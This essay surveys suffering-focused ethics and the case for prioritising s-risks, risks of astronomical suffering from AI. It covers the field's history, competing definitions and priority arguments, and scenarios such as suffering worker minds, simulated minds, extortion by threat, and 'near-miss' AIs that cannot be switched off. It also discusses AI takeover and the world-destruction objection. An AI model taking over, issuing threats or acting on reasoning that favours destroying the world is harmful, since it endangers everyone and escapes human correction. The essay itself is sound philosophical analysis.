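# Suffering-focused ethics and the case for prioritising risks of astronomical suffering from AI

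## What suffering-focused ethics and s-risks are

Suffering-focused ethics is an umbrella term for moral views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Lukas Gloor uses the term this way in *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) and adds that most such views are pluralistic, meaning that they hold that other things matter morally too.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering in cosmically significant amounts. Most s-risk scenarios are set in a distant future in which humans or AI systems settle space and create far more minds than have ever lived on Earth, perhaps including artificial ones. Since the early 2010s, a small group of writers has argued from suffering-focused views that people concerned with advanced AI should prioritise preventing such futures. Most earlier work on the long-term future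 focused on preventing human extinction.

### The main forms of suffering-focused ethics

Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), asks readers to imagine walking past a house in which someone is enduring torturous suffering that they could relieve at no risk to themselves. It is hard to think of anything more important to do at that moment. People who start from this reaction reach quite different theories, and one hypothetical case shows most of the differences. Suppose that pressing a button creates a remote planet with a billion new people who live long, happy lives and one new person whose life is nothing but torture. Nobody who already exists would notice. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering symmetrically, would press the button.

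**Strict negative utilitarianism** holds that only suffering counts and that the right act is the one that leaves the least of it. A strict negative utilitarian would refuse to press the button even if the only suffering that came with the billion happy lives were a single pinprick. They have no preference between an empty planet and a planet of unbroken bliss.

**Weighted (or weak) negative views** hold that happiness is good but suffering counts for more. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* says that, on these views, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Someone who counts the tortured life a thousand times as heavily as a happy one would press the button, but not if they counted it a trillion times as heavily. This number is the exchange rate, and much of the later argument about priorities depends on it.

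**Lexical views** hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of any good can outweigh it. The common version sets a threshold of severity. Someone who holds it would refuse to create any number of happy people if doing so caused suffering above the threshold, but may accept causing a pinprick. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) find the same intuition in the widespread belief that no number of minor pains adds up to something worse than torture. A stricter version gives all suffering this priority, so happiness matters only when choosing between options that involve equal suffering.

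**Antifrustrationism**, which the philosopher Christoph Fehige put forward in 1998, concerns preferences, not feelings. The website Socrethics quotes his axiom that what matters about preferences is "that they don't have a frustrated existence". Giving someone a new wish and fulfilling it at once therefore does her no good, though fulfilling a wish she already has spares her a frustration. Creating a billion people with every wish fulfilled would be neutral, but real people always have some unfulfilled wishes, so an antifrustrationist would not press a button that created them.

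**Tranquilism** is a view Gloor developed from Buddhist ideas about craving. In his formulation for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving, meaning a consciously felt need to change something about the present experience. Suppose a person half asleep under warm blankets learns that she could have the most intense pleasure of her life if she first walked through the cold for a minute. On this view, if she feels no pull towards the pleasure, she loses nothing by staying in bed. Likewise, a tranquilist would not regret leaving the happy billion uncreated.

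**The Asymmetry.** According to this principle, which covers only the creation of new lives, it is bad to create a life with more suffering than happiness and at best neutral to create one with more good than suffering. Its adherents would not press the button. But as DiGiovanni points out, the principle does not imply that reducing suffering takes priority over making existing people happier. If the billion people were already alive and the button would improve their lives, the Asymmetry would not determine whether to press it.

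The Asymmetry also has a technical difficulty. Sotala and Gloor cite the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who finds it remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory of value on which adding people is neutral. Fehige avoids the problem, but on his view a new life is at best neutral, and only if it contains no frustrated preferences.

These theories differ on whether happiness is a positive good. It is a positive good on weighted views and the usual lexical views, and the Asymmetry is compatible with happiness being a positive good for people who exist. Strict negative utilitarianism, antifrustrationism and tranquilism include no independent good. The Center for Reducing Suffering calls views of wellbeing without an independent good "minimalist", and counts tranquilism among them. Pleasure can still have instrumental value on such views, because it displaces suffering, and a life can be worth living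 and protecting for what it does for others.

Prioritarianism is closely related to suffering-focused ethics. Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. They need not think suffering is special, but if they give enough extra weight to the worse off and count all minds everywhere, they too will focus mainly on those in the worst conditions.

### From Tomasik's essay to two research centres

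Brian Tomasik, an American writer on animal welfare and ethics who trained in computer science, wrote *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in 2011. In 2013 he helped found the Foundational Research Institute as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation. (Effective altruism is a movement of people who look for ways to do the most good with limited resources.) In September 2016 David Althaus and Gloor published the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, which gave the priority argument its standard form. They credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term s-risk, and their bibliography dates his essay to 2013 rather than 2011.

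The idea reached a wider audience in 2017, when Max Daniel presented it for the institute at an effective altruism conference in Boston (*S-risks*, 2017). Sotala and Gloor's journal article came out the same year. The institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020. Around the same time, Vinding and Tobias Baumann founded a separate organisation, the Center for Reducing Suffering.

### How the definition of s-risk changed

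Althaus and Gloor at first defined an s-risk as an event that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Sotala and Gloor kept this absolute threshold in 2017 and added that the suffering must be severe.

A civilisation can pass such a threshold by size alone. In a large enough population of people who live excellent lives but occasionally have headaches, the headaches could add up to more suffering than Earth's entire history contains. Under the 2016 wording, this future is an s-risk, although hardly anyone would want to prevent it. A reader made a similar complaint in 2018 in the comments on *Launching the EAF Fund*, the Effective Altruism Foundation's announcement of a fund for work on s-risks. The foundation had said that the fund would address "worst-case risks", but the explanation of s-risks at the time gave as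 an example a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones, which the reader thought sounded like "a pretty amazing outcome". One of the fund's managers replied that he and his colleagues were already considering narrowing the term to the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected future suffering.

Under the revised definition, an event is an s-risk only if it involves a significant amount of suffering relative to all the expected future suffering that people can influence. The galaxy with headaches therefore no longer qualifies if there is a realistic chance of something far worse that someone could prevent. Besides answering the complaints, the revision was meant to keep trivial cases from making s-risks as a class look unimportant, even to people who care a great deal about suffering.

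The new wording appears in the text of Althaus and Gloor's *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering* (2019) that gives August 2019 as the date of its last edit, but the wording is probably a little later than that. The abstract in a library record of the 2019 version still has the older phrase about astronomical quantities. The people who announced the change in the fund discussion also wrote as staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a name the institute took only in 2020.

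Another participant in the Effective Altruism Foundation discussion described problems with defining s-risks relative to expected future suffering. If a terrible event is almost certain to happen, expected future suffering already includes it. Its occurrence would barely raise the expectation, so on one reading of the definition it would not be an s-risk. One can fix this by comparing the world in which the event happens with the world in which it does not, and asking whether the difference is large relative to the total. Even then, whether an event counts depends on beliefs about unrelated events. Someone who learns that a second, much larger catastrophe is more likely than she thought may have to stop counting the first as an s-risk, although nothing about it has changed.

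Both definitions are still in use. Baumann's introductory *S-risk FAQ* now uses the relative definition, but *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, an entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, still uses the comparison with Earth's past.

### S-risks, existential risks and extinction

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", defined it in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction risk is one kind of existential risk. If humanity survived under an AI whose values every present-day human would consider worthless, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction.

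In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk lumps together events that would end humanity and events that would fill its future with suffering. In their example, a future already contains 10^35 happy individuals, and an event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. They classify the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because civilisation has still survived and flourished on an immense scale.

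Sotala and Gloor cite published estimates that allow for 10^25 minds around a single star. At that density, the unhappy population in the example would fit around one star, and the happy population would need ten billion stars. There is one miserable being for every ten billion happy ones, or roughly one person on a planet slightly more populous than today's Earth. That proportion is very small, but the number of miserable beings exceeds the number of humans who have ever lived by many orders of magnitude.

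Althaus and Gloor kept the example when the definition changed, but it is now less certain to count as an s-risk. If the suffering that people can expect and influence amounts to 10^26 miserable lives, the event accounts for a tenth of it and is plainly significant. If it amounts to 10^30, the event accounts for a hundred-thousandth, and it is hard to see why it should qualify. They do not say which figure they have in mind. The revised wording does make clearer what the risk consists of. In the version that drew the complaint, the s-risk was an event leading to the whole future, including its happy people. It is now the addition of the unhappy beings, which everyone has reason to prevent.

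In his talk, Daniel instead introduced s-risks as the worst subclass of existential risks. He used two dimensions from Bostrom, scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). His example came from the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a man breaks the will of Greta, an uploaded human mind, by speeding up her time so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The severity is extreme, but only one person is affected, so the story does not depict an s-risk. It would if many orders of magnitude more individuals suffered this way.

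Whether every s-risk is also an existential risk depends on what "potential" means in Bostrom's definition. People with different values will disagree about this, and no definition will remove the disagreement. Daniel later qualified his claim with the case of a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering can say that humanity has fulfilled its potential, and that an s-risk has therefore occurred without an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks so much suffering is incompatible with fulfilling that potential will call the outcome both.

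Sotala and Gloor use a finer scale to compare such futures with extinction, scoring a predominantly happy life +1, a predominantly unhappy life −1 and non-existence 0. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a possibly tiny fraction of the population suffers enough to overwhelm all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all the lives that will ever exist, so the total is below zero and even a classical utilitarian would judge extinction better. Althaus and Gloor's example, with its 10^25 suffering beings, meets only the first definition. A classical utilitarian might accept that suffering for the sake of the other 10^35 beings, and only the stronger suffering-focused views would rank that future as worse than an empty one.

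### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about, and most later writers have adopted its categories.

Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching some goal produces a great deal of suffering as a by-product. Those responsible are either indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to give up enough to avoid it. In factory farming, for example, nobody wants the animals to suffer, but miserable conditions are the cheapest way to supply meat. According to DiGiovanni, about 70 billion land animals a year were being killed for meat by 2020. An AI could similarly cause suffering by simulating sentient beings to learn about psychology, or by running programs that contain suffering subroutines, which are processes inside a larger computation that are enough like pain in animals to count, on some views,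 as suffering. Baumann adds entertainment to the list, since violent games could cause suffering if their characters were sentient.

Factory farming is not an s-risk in Baumann's scheme, because he requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. Other definitions compare the suffering with Earth's past or with the expected future instead.

Agential s-risks involve agents who intend the harm. Sadism is the simplest motive, but Baumann also names hatred between groups and the wish for revenge. He thinks powerful people with malevolent personalities make all of these more dangerous. He also includes threats. In an escalating conflict, one side may threaten to bring about the worst outcome it can to make the other yield, and may then carry out the threat. Like Greta's tormentor, such an agent need not value suffering for its own sake. Daniel therefore treats conflict as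 a separate route from both evil intent and accident.

Natural s-risks arise without the action of any powerful agent. Wild animals, which make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, face hunger, disease and predation. If lives like theirs were common on many planets, that would be a natural s-risk. If humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would instead class the result as an incidental s-risk. He considers natural s-risks the least worrying kind, since no one has observed life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He also warns that the scenarios listed so far may be only a small fraction of s-risks, just as a medieval scholar's list of future weapons would have left out the atomic bomb.

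## How the weight given to suffering changes priorities

In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that people with suffering-focused values should address s-risks before they address extinction risks. They do not number their premises, but the argument needs four:

1. Value: preventing suffering matters more than creating a similar amount of happiness.
2. Expected suffering: the long-term future can be expected to contain a great deal of suffering, and more than most people who think about it assume.
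3. Tractability: people alive today can do something to reduce that suffering.
4. Neglectedness: few people are trying, so extra work should achieve more than it would in a crowded field.

The value premise can be stronger or weaker, and the other three premises determine how strong it has to be. Althaus and Gloor concede that if the people who control the future care about both happiness and suffering, there is more happiness to create than suffering to prevent. Someone who gives suffering only a little extra weight could therefore still prioritise survival. Althaus and Gloor answer this by appealing to tractability and neglectedness, but most of the philosophical dispute is about the value premise.

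### The lottery over possible futures

Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a possible future. A tiny portion of the tickets are utopias by almost anyone's standards. Other good tickets contain vast happiness and perhaps some serious suffering, while the bad ones contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preventing extinction buys more tickets without changing the mix. The more someone cares about suffering relative to happiness, the less attractive the lottery becomes. In their view, preventing extinction is good by a person's values only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than the ratio she thinks is needed for happiness to outweigh suffering.

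Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and that a future in which it survives has expected happiness H = 100 and expected suffering S = 1. Extinction counts as zero. For someone with exchange rate k, a surviving future is worth 100 − k. She can fund one of two projects. The survival project raises the chance of survival by 0.001, which is worth 0.001(100 − k). The suffering project cuts expected suffering by 0.1% if humanity survives, which is worth 0.5 × 0.001 × k, or 0.0005k.

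| Exchange rate k | Survival project | Suffering project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.099 | +0.0005 |
| 50 | +0.050 | +0.025 |
| 80 | +0.020 | +0.040 |
| 100 | 0 | +0.050 |
| 200 | −0.100 | +0.100 |

The suffering project is better once the exchange rate, k, exceeds about 67, but the survival project does harm only when k exceeds 100. Someone whose exchange rate is 80 should therefore spend her money on reducing suffering, even though she would be glad if humanity survived. Althaus and Gloor's argument requires only that reducing suffering take priority, not that survival be bad.

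The crossover point depends on facts as well as values. If the suffering project cut suffering by 1% instead of 0.1%, it would be better at exchange rates above about 17. Some prominent effective altruists told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. On that estimate, the crossover rises to about 667,000, and almost nobody with a finite exchange rate would put s-risks first. A classical utilitarian (k = 1) would prefer the suffering project only if H were below 1.5.

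The model also assumes that no happiness or suffering follows human extinction. That may be roughly right for a pandemic that kills everyone, but an AI that killed humanity might settle space and create sentient beings. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, considers this a crucial difference between AI and other causes of extinction. Suppose an AI takeover would produce half as much suffering as a human future and no happiness. Anyone with an exchange rate below 200 would then judge preventing the takeover to be good. If the takeover would instead produce as much suffering as the human future, preventing it would be good at every exchange rate.

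If a pandemic wiped out humanity, aliens might later settle the region of space that humans would have settled. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, supposes that they would cause twice as much suffering as humans would. Human settlement would then lead to less expected suffering if the chance of the aliens coming was above 50%. Once he adds a 50% chance that humane values lose control of Earth's own expansion, this threshold rises to 75%, and he finds it hard to believe that aliens are that likely to come.

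Many real projects affect both humanity's chance of survival and the quality of its future. Althaus and Gloor expect greater global stability to improve both. Disaster shelters may help humanity survive, but they could make the future worse if the civilisation that survivors rebuilt had worse values or fiercer arms races.

### The world-destruction objection

Anyone in the example with an exchange rate above 100 has to regard humanity's survival as bad. A strict negative utilitarian has to do so however happy the future would be. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this into the standard objection to negative utilitarianism. He argued that a negative utilitarian should support destroying the world, even violently, because that would cause less suffering than letting everyday life continue.

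In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord repeated the objection for friends in the effective altruism movement who held such views, and added cases without violence. In one, the inhabitants of a utopia without suffering are about to lose nearly all their joy, leaving muzak and potatoes as their only pleasures. A strict negative utilitarian would have no reason to prevent this. Someone who gives all suffering lexical priority would even have to cause it if that spared one inhabitant a pinprick. In a reply, Knutsson (2016) complained that Ord makes strong claims without pointing readers to the published work that challenges them.

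Knutsson's 2019 paper responds to the violent version of the objection, that negative utilitarianism implies killing everyone to prevent suffering. He points out that classical utilitarianism implies someone should painlessly kill everyone in a paradise if she could replace them with beings whose total wellbeing would be slightly higher. He finds this worse than the negative utilitarian's verdict, because killing to prevent harm is generally among the least objectionable kinds of killing, unlike killing to make room for happier beings. A classical utilitarian might answer that the situation will never arise in practice, but a negative utilitarian can also give practical reasons against killing everyone: if only humans died, wild animals might multiply, and if all sentient life died, it could evolve again.

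The comparison is an effective reply to critics who are classical utilitarians, as many who have raised the objection were. It does not help against someone who rejects both theories because both can require killing everyone, and Knutsson does not claim it does.

The objection is also weaker against people whose claim is only about which outcomes are better. In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) notes that someone can believe that no amount of happiness outweighs a sufficiently terrible life and still have strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on the value of outcomes. The threshold for a sufficiently terrible life could also be so extreme that nobody can be confident such a life will ever occur. Vinding, commenting on Mogensen's paper for the Center for Reducing Suffering, adds that humanity might reduce extreme suffering on balance, for instance by abolishing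 its biological basis, though he does not say this is the most likely outcome.

Althaus and Gloor can avoid much of the objection because their conclusion does not require strict negative utilitarianism. In the example, someone with an exchange rate between 67 and 100 would put s-risks first and still want humanity to survive. Someone with a higher rate would have to either accept that extinction is the better outcome or deny that people should always bring about the better outcome.

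### Thresholds and exchange rates

Lexical threshold views avoid the pinprick problem, but Ord argues that any such threshold is very hard to believe. He considers a long series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely worse than the one below it, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a large enough amount should outweigh agony. A defender of the threshold must say that somewhere in the series a barely noticeable difference makes a pain infinitely worse, or accept a similar jump in the number of pinpricks or the value of happiness.

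Mogensen shows that rejecting the threshold also has a cost. He starts from two claims that he expects many people to find plausible:

- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living.
- Enough lives that are not worth living, even barely, can outweigh any population of happy lives.

He also assumes that one can rank any two populations, that the ranking is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to it. Suppose one tortured life were no worse than a thousand barely bad lives. Then two would be no worse than two thousand, three no worse than three thousand, and so on, which contradicts the claim about torture. One tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of barely bad lives. Enough barely bad lives outweigh any happy population, so one tortured life does too.

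Ord's series of pains is equally a reason to doubt the claim about torture, so this does not refute him. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, but if his structural assumptions hold, anyone who rejects it must give up one of the two claims. They could say that enough barely bad lives are worse than billions of lives of agony, or that some lives are so good that they justify any number of barely bad ones. Dropping the assumption that all populations can be ranked helps little, because a weaker threshold still follows.

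Uncertainty is a bigger problem for a threshold view than the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, and s-risks are always uncertain. If no amount of happiness can outweigh one tortured life, it is unclear whether happiness can outweigh a one-in-a-billion chance of such a life. If it cannot, almost anything that lets history continue is wrong on this view. Otherwise, the view needs a further rule for small probabilities.

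A finite exchange rate avoids this problem, but Ord doubts that it is coherent. He asks what a unit of happiness is if a unit of suffering counts ten times as much. If units measure moral importance, a unit of each is equally important by definition, and the view is classical utilitarianism. If they measure how much an experience adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing, the view implies that some trades that benefit everyone are bad. For example, suppose everyone wants to accept five units of suffering to gain ten units of happiness. Any exchange rate above two implies that this trade is bad.

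Althaus and Gloor acknowledge part of the difficulty, writing that estimates of the ratio of happiness to suffering mean nothing without a specified exchange rate, and that comparing the two takes subjective judgement. Ord's example is a good reason not to apply a high exchange rate to choices people make for themselves. It has less bearing on s-risks, where the beings who suffer are mostly not the ones who get the happiness. One could give suffering extra weight only when someone other than the sufferer benefits, but that would require a more complicated calculation than the sum in the worked example.

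### Intuitions that evolution may have distorted

Some critics accept that suffering seems more important than happiness but explain the impression away. In a 2012 essay, Carl Shulman pointed out that a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single act of sex increases it. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Engineered minds need not share this imbalance, and Shulman expected by default that a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain.

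In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Vinding responds that the assumption of symmetry between pleasure and pain needs an argument. He thinks even equally intense pleasure and pain might differ in moral importance, since nobody is harmed if a possible pleasure never exists, whereas someone in agony needs help. He also suggests that evolution biases people in the other direction, because the strong drive it gave them to go on existing may incline them to believe that happiness can make up for suffering. If future minds compete as animals have, he adds, intense suffering may remain useful for motivating them.

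Shulman's point mainly concerns how much happiness the future could contain, so in the worked example it would raise H. Whether it should also lower the exchange rate k depends on why someone gives suffering extra weight. If their only reason is that the worst pains they can imagine seem stronger than the best pleasures, they should probably lower k. If they think relieving suffering is urgent in a way that creating happiness is not, the evolutionary story gives them much less reason to lower it. Vinding cites people, including himself and an experienced meditator, who have compared intense pleasures with milder pains and still see an asymmetry. This is weak evidence because it comes from a few people who already hold the view. The two proposed biases point in opposite directions, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

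### Risks imposed on other people

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) reaches a similar priority without an exchange rate. He draws on the ethics of risk, which studies when people may expose others to danger. Imposing a risk is harder to justify when the possible harm is great, when the people at risk have not consented, and when someone else makes the decision and gets the benefit. Knutsson adds that imposing a risk is especially hard to justify for a "pure benefit", one that does not reduce anything bad. For example, it may be right to drive a badly injured person to hospital a little too fast, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but not to drive that way to make someone's pleasure more intense.

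He believes that settling space to create happy lives has all these faults. The victims of a terrible future would probably be different individuals from those who would have enjoyed a good one, so they would bear the risk for others' sake. He does not regard a failure to create happy lives as a disaster, any more than a lifeless planet is one. The deaths in an extinction matter to him in the same way as deaths in any other mass catastrophe. He doubts that losing a species or a civilisation also matters, but if it does, one would have to weigh that loss against the extreme suffering of individuals.

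Knutsson concludes that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least do not increase, the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. His examples include moral improvement and helping victims of wars of aggression in ways that discourage future wars.

This rule is stricter than it looks, because raising the chance of survival from 50% to 50.1%, as in the worked example, also makes the suffering of a surviving future more likely. To leave expected suffering unchanged, the same measure would have to reduce suffering in those futures by about 0.2%. An effective pandemic vaccine might fail that test because it makes survival more likely. If Knutsson applied the rule only to how bad the future is if humanity survives, the vaccine would pass, but so would most other ways of preventing extinction. It is also unclear whether saving people's lives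 imposes a risk on their distant descendants in the way that reckless driving imposes one on pedestrians. Knutsson raises a related doubt about whether deciding not to have a child imposes any risk on others, and leaves it open.

### Why they advise cooperation

None of this leads Tomasik, Althaus or Gloor to recommend working against human survival. Tomasik thinks suffering reducers have only a very small chance of stopping space colonisation, and that those who keep developing the technology will end up with most of the world's power. He proposes a bargain in which suffering reducers would let others pursue their plans for space, and in return the colonisers would take stronger precautions, such as not spreading wildlife or running simulations that contain suffering. He prefers a good chance of getting part of what he wants to a tiny chance of getting all of it. He also sees about a 30%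 chance that technological development prevents more suffering than it causes, in which case opposing it would be a mistake even by his own values.

Tomasik compares the situation to an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or to defect by exploiting the other. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, the best-performing strategies never defected first. Tomasik infers that suffering reducers should not defect first either, although they may respond temporarily if the other side ignores their concerns. He also worries that hostility would make them a despised group whose ideas nobody takes seriously.

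The game fits this situation only loosely, because a small group of suffering reducers has far less to offer or withhold than the people building the technology. A bargain is more plausible where the concessions are small. If avoiding a painful simulation would barely hinder a space programme, its supporters may agree out of ordinary decency, without needing much in return.

Althaus and Gloor also appeal to moral uncertainty. In a "moral parliament", each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be correct, and the delegates then bargain over what to do. Althaus and Gloor expect suffering reduction to get many votes and conclude that significant resources should go to reducing s-risks.

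Whether moral uncertainty supports their priority depends on how one handles it. Suppose someone is 90% confident in an exchange rate of 1 and 10% confident in a rate of 1,000. If she assumes that a unit of happiness has the same value on both views and takes the average, her exchange rate is 100.9, and the survival project in the example becomes slightly harmful. If she keeps the same beliefs but assumes instead that a unit of suffering has the same value on both views, her effective rate is about 1.1, and the survival project is easily the better choice.

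A parliament avoids that choice by dividing influence instead of averaging values. If influence follows seats, the suffering-focused view gets about a tenth of it. That would justify more work on s-risks if they currently receive less than a tenth of resources, but it would not put them first. For someone who is 90% confident in the suffering-focused view, the same procedure gives a tenth of the influence to people who want to ensure survival. Moral uncertainty therefore supports giving s-risks a share of resources and weakens the case for putting them first. Vinding would probably give suffering-focused delegates more seats. In a 2022 piece for the Center for Reducing Suffering, he argued that the public's views on population ethics, on average, imply that avoiding futures with large numbers of miserable beings should be a priority.

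Althaus and Gloor accept that moral uncertainty gives even people who care strongly about suffering a reason to support some work on survival, because a surviving humanity can learn more and change course. Tomasik replies that this option is valuable only if future people act well on what they learn. He expects that most people who discovered an enormous new source of computing power would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Humanity would also lose the option if it survived into a future that nobody could change, so wanting to keep humanity's choices open is also a reason to work on s-risks.

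## How AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, and how likely that is

The second premise of the argument for prioritising s-risks is that the long-term future will, in expectation, contain a great deal of suffering. Its defenders mostly describe futures in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) controls vast resources. In many of these futures, suffering occurs even though nobody wants it.

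### Worker minds

Pain helps animals avoid damage. Sotala and Gloor reason that because evolution produced pain, it may be the simplest way to make an agent behave usefully. An AI that settled space would need robots to build and repair things, and perhaps software agents to plan the work. If agents that felt pain did this work most efficiently, an AI with no concern for suffering would build them. Humans evolved empathy because they depended on one another, but an AI without rivals would not have that reason to care about its workers.

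These workers might feel little happiness to offset their pain. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build up an individual's skills and resources. An AI might need its workers to flee from danger but not to play. This is a guess, since it applies a hypothesis about human emotions to artificial minds.

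Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, adds that a robot might suffer without physical pain, because failing at its task could distress it. He also suggests there may be fewer such minds, because once a factory runs smoothly, simple machines with fixed routines could do nearly all the work. He quotes Schneider, who points out that people need consciousness mainly for unfamiliar tasks, and that a superintelligence would find little unfamiliar. The number of suffering workers therefore depends on how much of the AI's work stays unpredictable.

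Even an AI that cared about suffering might accept it to settle space sooner. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling space means the loss of 10^14 potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a classical utilitarian AI that takes this figure literally and so would use robots that suffer if designing painless ones took too long.

### Simulations

Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime". An AI trying to predict human behaviour could simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them and then delete them. It might simulate the evolution of life on many planets, including the hunger and predation, to find out how common other civilisations are. It might also simulate battles to choose its strategy in a war.

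The AI could avoid most of this suffering if simpler models gave equally good predictions, but Tomasik doubts that they always would. He cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, which holds that the behaviour of some systems can be found only by running them step by step. But he also thinks that simulating a planet in full physical detail would take a computer at least as large as the planet. He suggests that an AI would model most of the planet roughly and save the detail for what interested it, such as living organisms. The simulations would then need much less computing power but would still contain minds.

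### Threats and cruelty

An AI that cares about suffering is vulnerable to extortion. A rival that is indifferent to suffering could threaten to create billions of suffering minds unless the AI gives up territory, and might carry out the threat so that others believe the next one. One proposed defence is to give the AI a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal, so that threats target it instead of what the AI's maker cares about.

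In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect few resources to go into blackmail of this kind, because uncooperative acts are bad for everyone. But wars are also bad for nearly everyone who fights them, and people still fail to reach the bargains that would prevent them.

Some people would cause suffering without any strategic reason. Sotala and Gloor point to the Roman crowds who watched gladiators and to the widespread wish today to see criminals suffer. Advanced technology could keep a prisoner alive and in pain indefinitely. If games had sentient characters, the victims could far outnumber the players, because players already kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents.

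Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI whose makers tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, that would be about 8,000 planets or galaxies.

### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals come close to human values but are wrong in a way that produces great suffering. Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering gives two simplified examples. In one, SignFlip, engineers give an AI a perfect mathematical description of human values, V, and tell it to maximise V. An error reverses the sign, so the AI maximises −V and fills every galaxy it can reach with what humans consider worst. A more accurate description of human values makes this outcome worse.

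In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy minds as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. It fills space with minds that have depression, anxiety or other mental illnesses. Each mind would suffer far less than in SignFlip, because the AI is not trying to cause suffering.

Tomasik hopes that SignFlip is unrealistic, since engineers could check for such errors, for instance by having independent teams describe the same values. More generally, he argues that partly successful alignment could be the most dangerous kind. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no special reason to create anything like a person. If an AI's goals match human values and people stay in control of it, they can notice and correct mistakes. An AI between these two cases is one that tries to create humanlike minds, gets them wrong and cannot be switched off.

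The risk of a near miss is close to zero without any alignment research, rises as AI goals approach human values and falls again as alignment nears perfection. More research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far alignment has already progressed.

This curve describes only near misses. Tomasik does not think it obvious that near-miss AIs would cause more suffering overall than other AIs. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough human values to avoid creating the worst forms of agony, whereas a paperclip-making AI would simulate torture whenever the results were useful.

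### AI that does what people want

An AI could also cause enormous suffering without any engineering mistake. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, stress this possibility and list it separately from human misuse and misaligned AI. Their examples include expanding factory farming, spreading wild-animal suffering and creating suffering digital minds as a by-product. An AI that learned its values from what people buy would learn that cheap meat matters more than the lives of farm animals. If it also locked in those values, later generations could not correct them.

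People who work on AI governance have so far done little about this. According to an article from the Center for Reducing Suffering, the field systematically excludes animals' interests.

Before the 2026 paper, Sotala and Gloor had already warned that an AI taught to care only about humans, or about sufficiently humanlike minds, might ignore all other suffering. Leighton and Veldran blame society's values, which better alignment techniques would faithfully pass on to AI.

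Sotala and Gloor attribute a more hopeful view to a writer named West. He thinks people who support factory farming are generally lazy rather than evil. If meat grown from cells became cheaper, factory farming could end without any change in values. West admits that the same laziness could lead to games full of sentient characters.

### Tomasik's estimates

Tomasik estimates that if humans or their descendants settle space, there is about a 70% chance that they will cause more suffering than they prevent. His estimate leaves out happiness, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still want to settle space.

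Space settlers might prevent suffering by rescuing animals on other planets, but nobody has found animals there. Even if they were common, life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy that stars give off. A civilisation that captured the rest could run so many minds that even a low rate of suffering among them would add up to more than all the suffering it had relieved.

He has also used numbers he calls "made-up", in arbitrary units, to compare an uncontrolled AI with one inspired by human values. Negative numbers stand for suffering and positive ones for suffering prevented.

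| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
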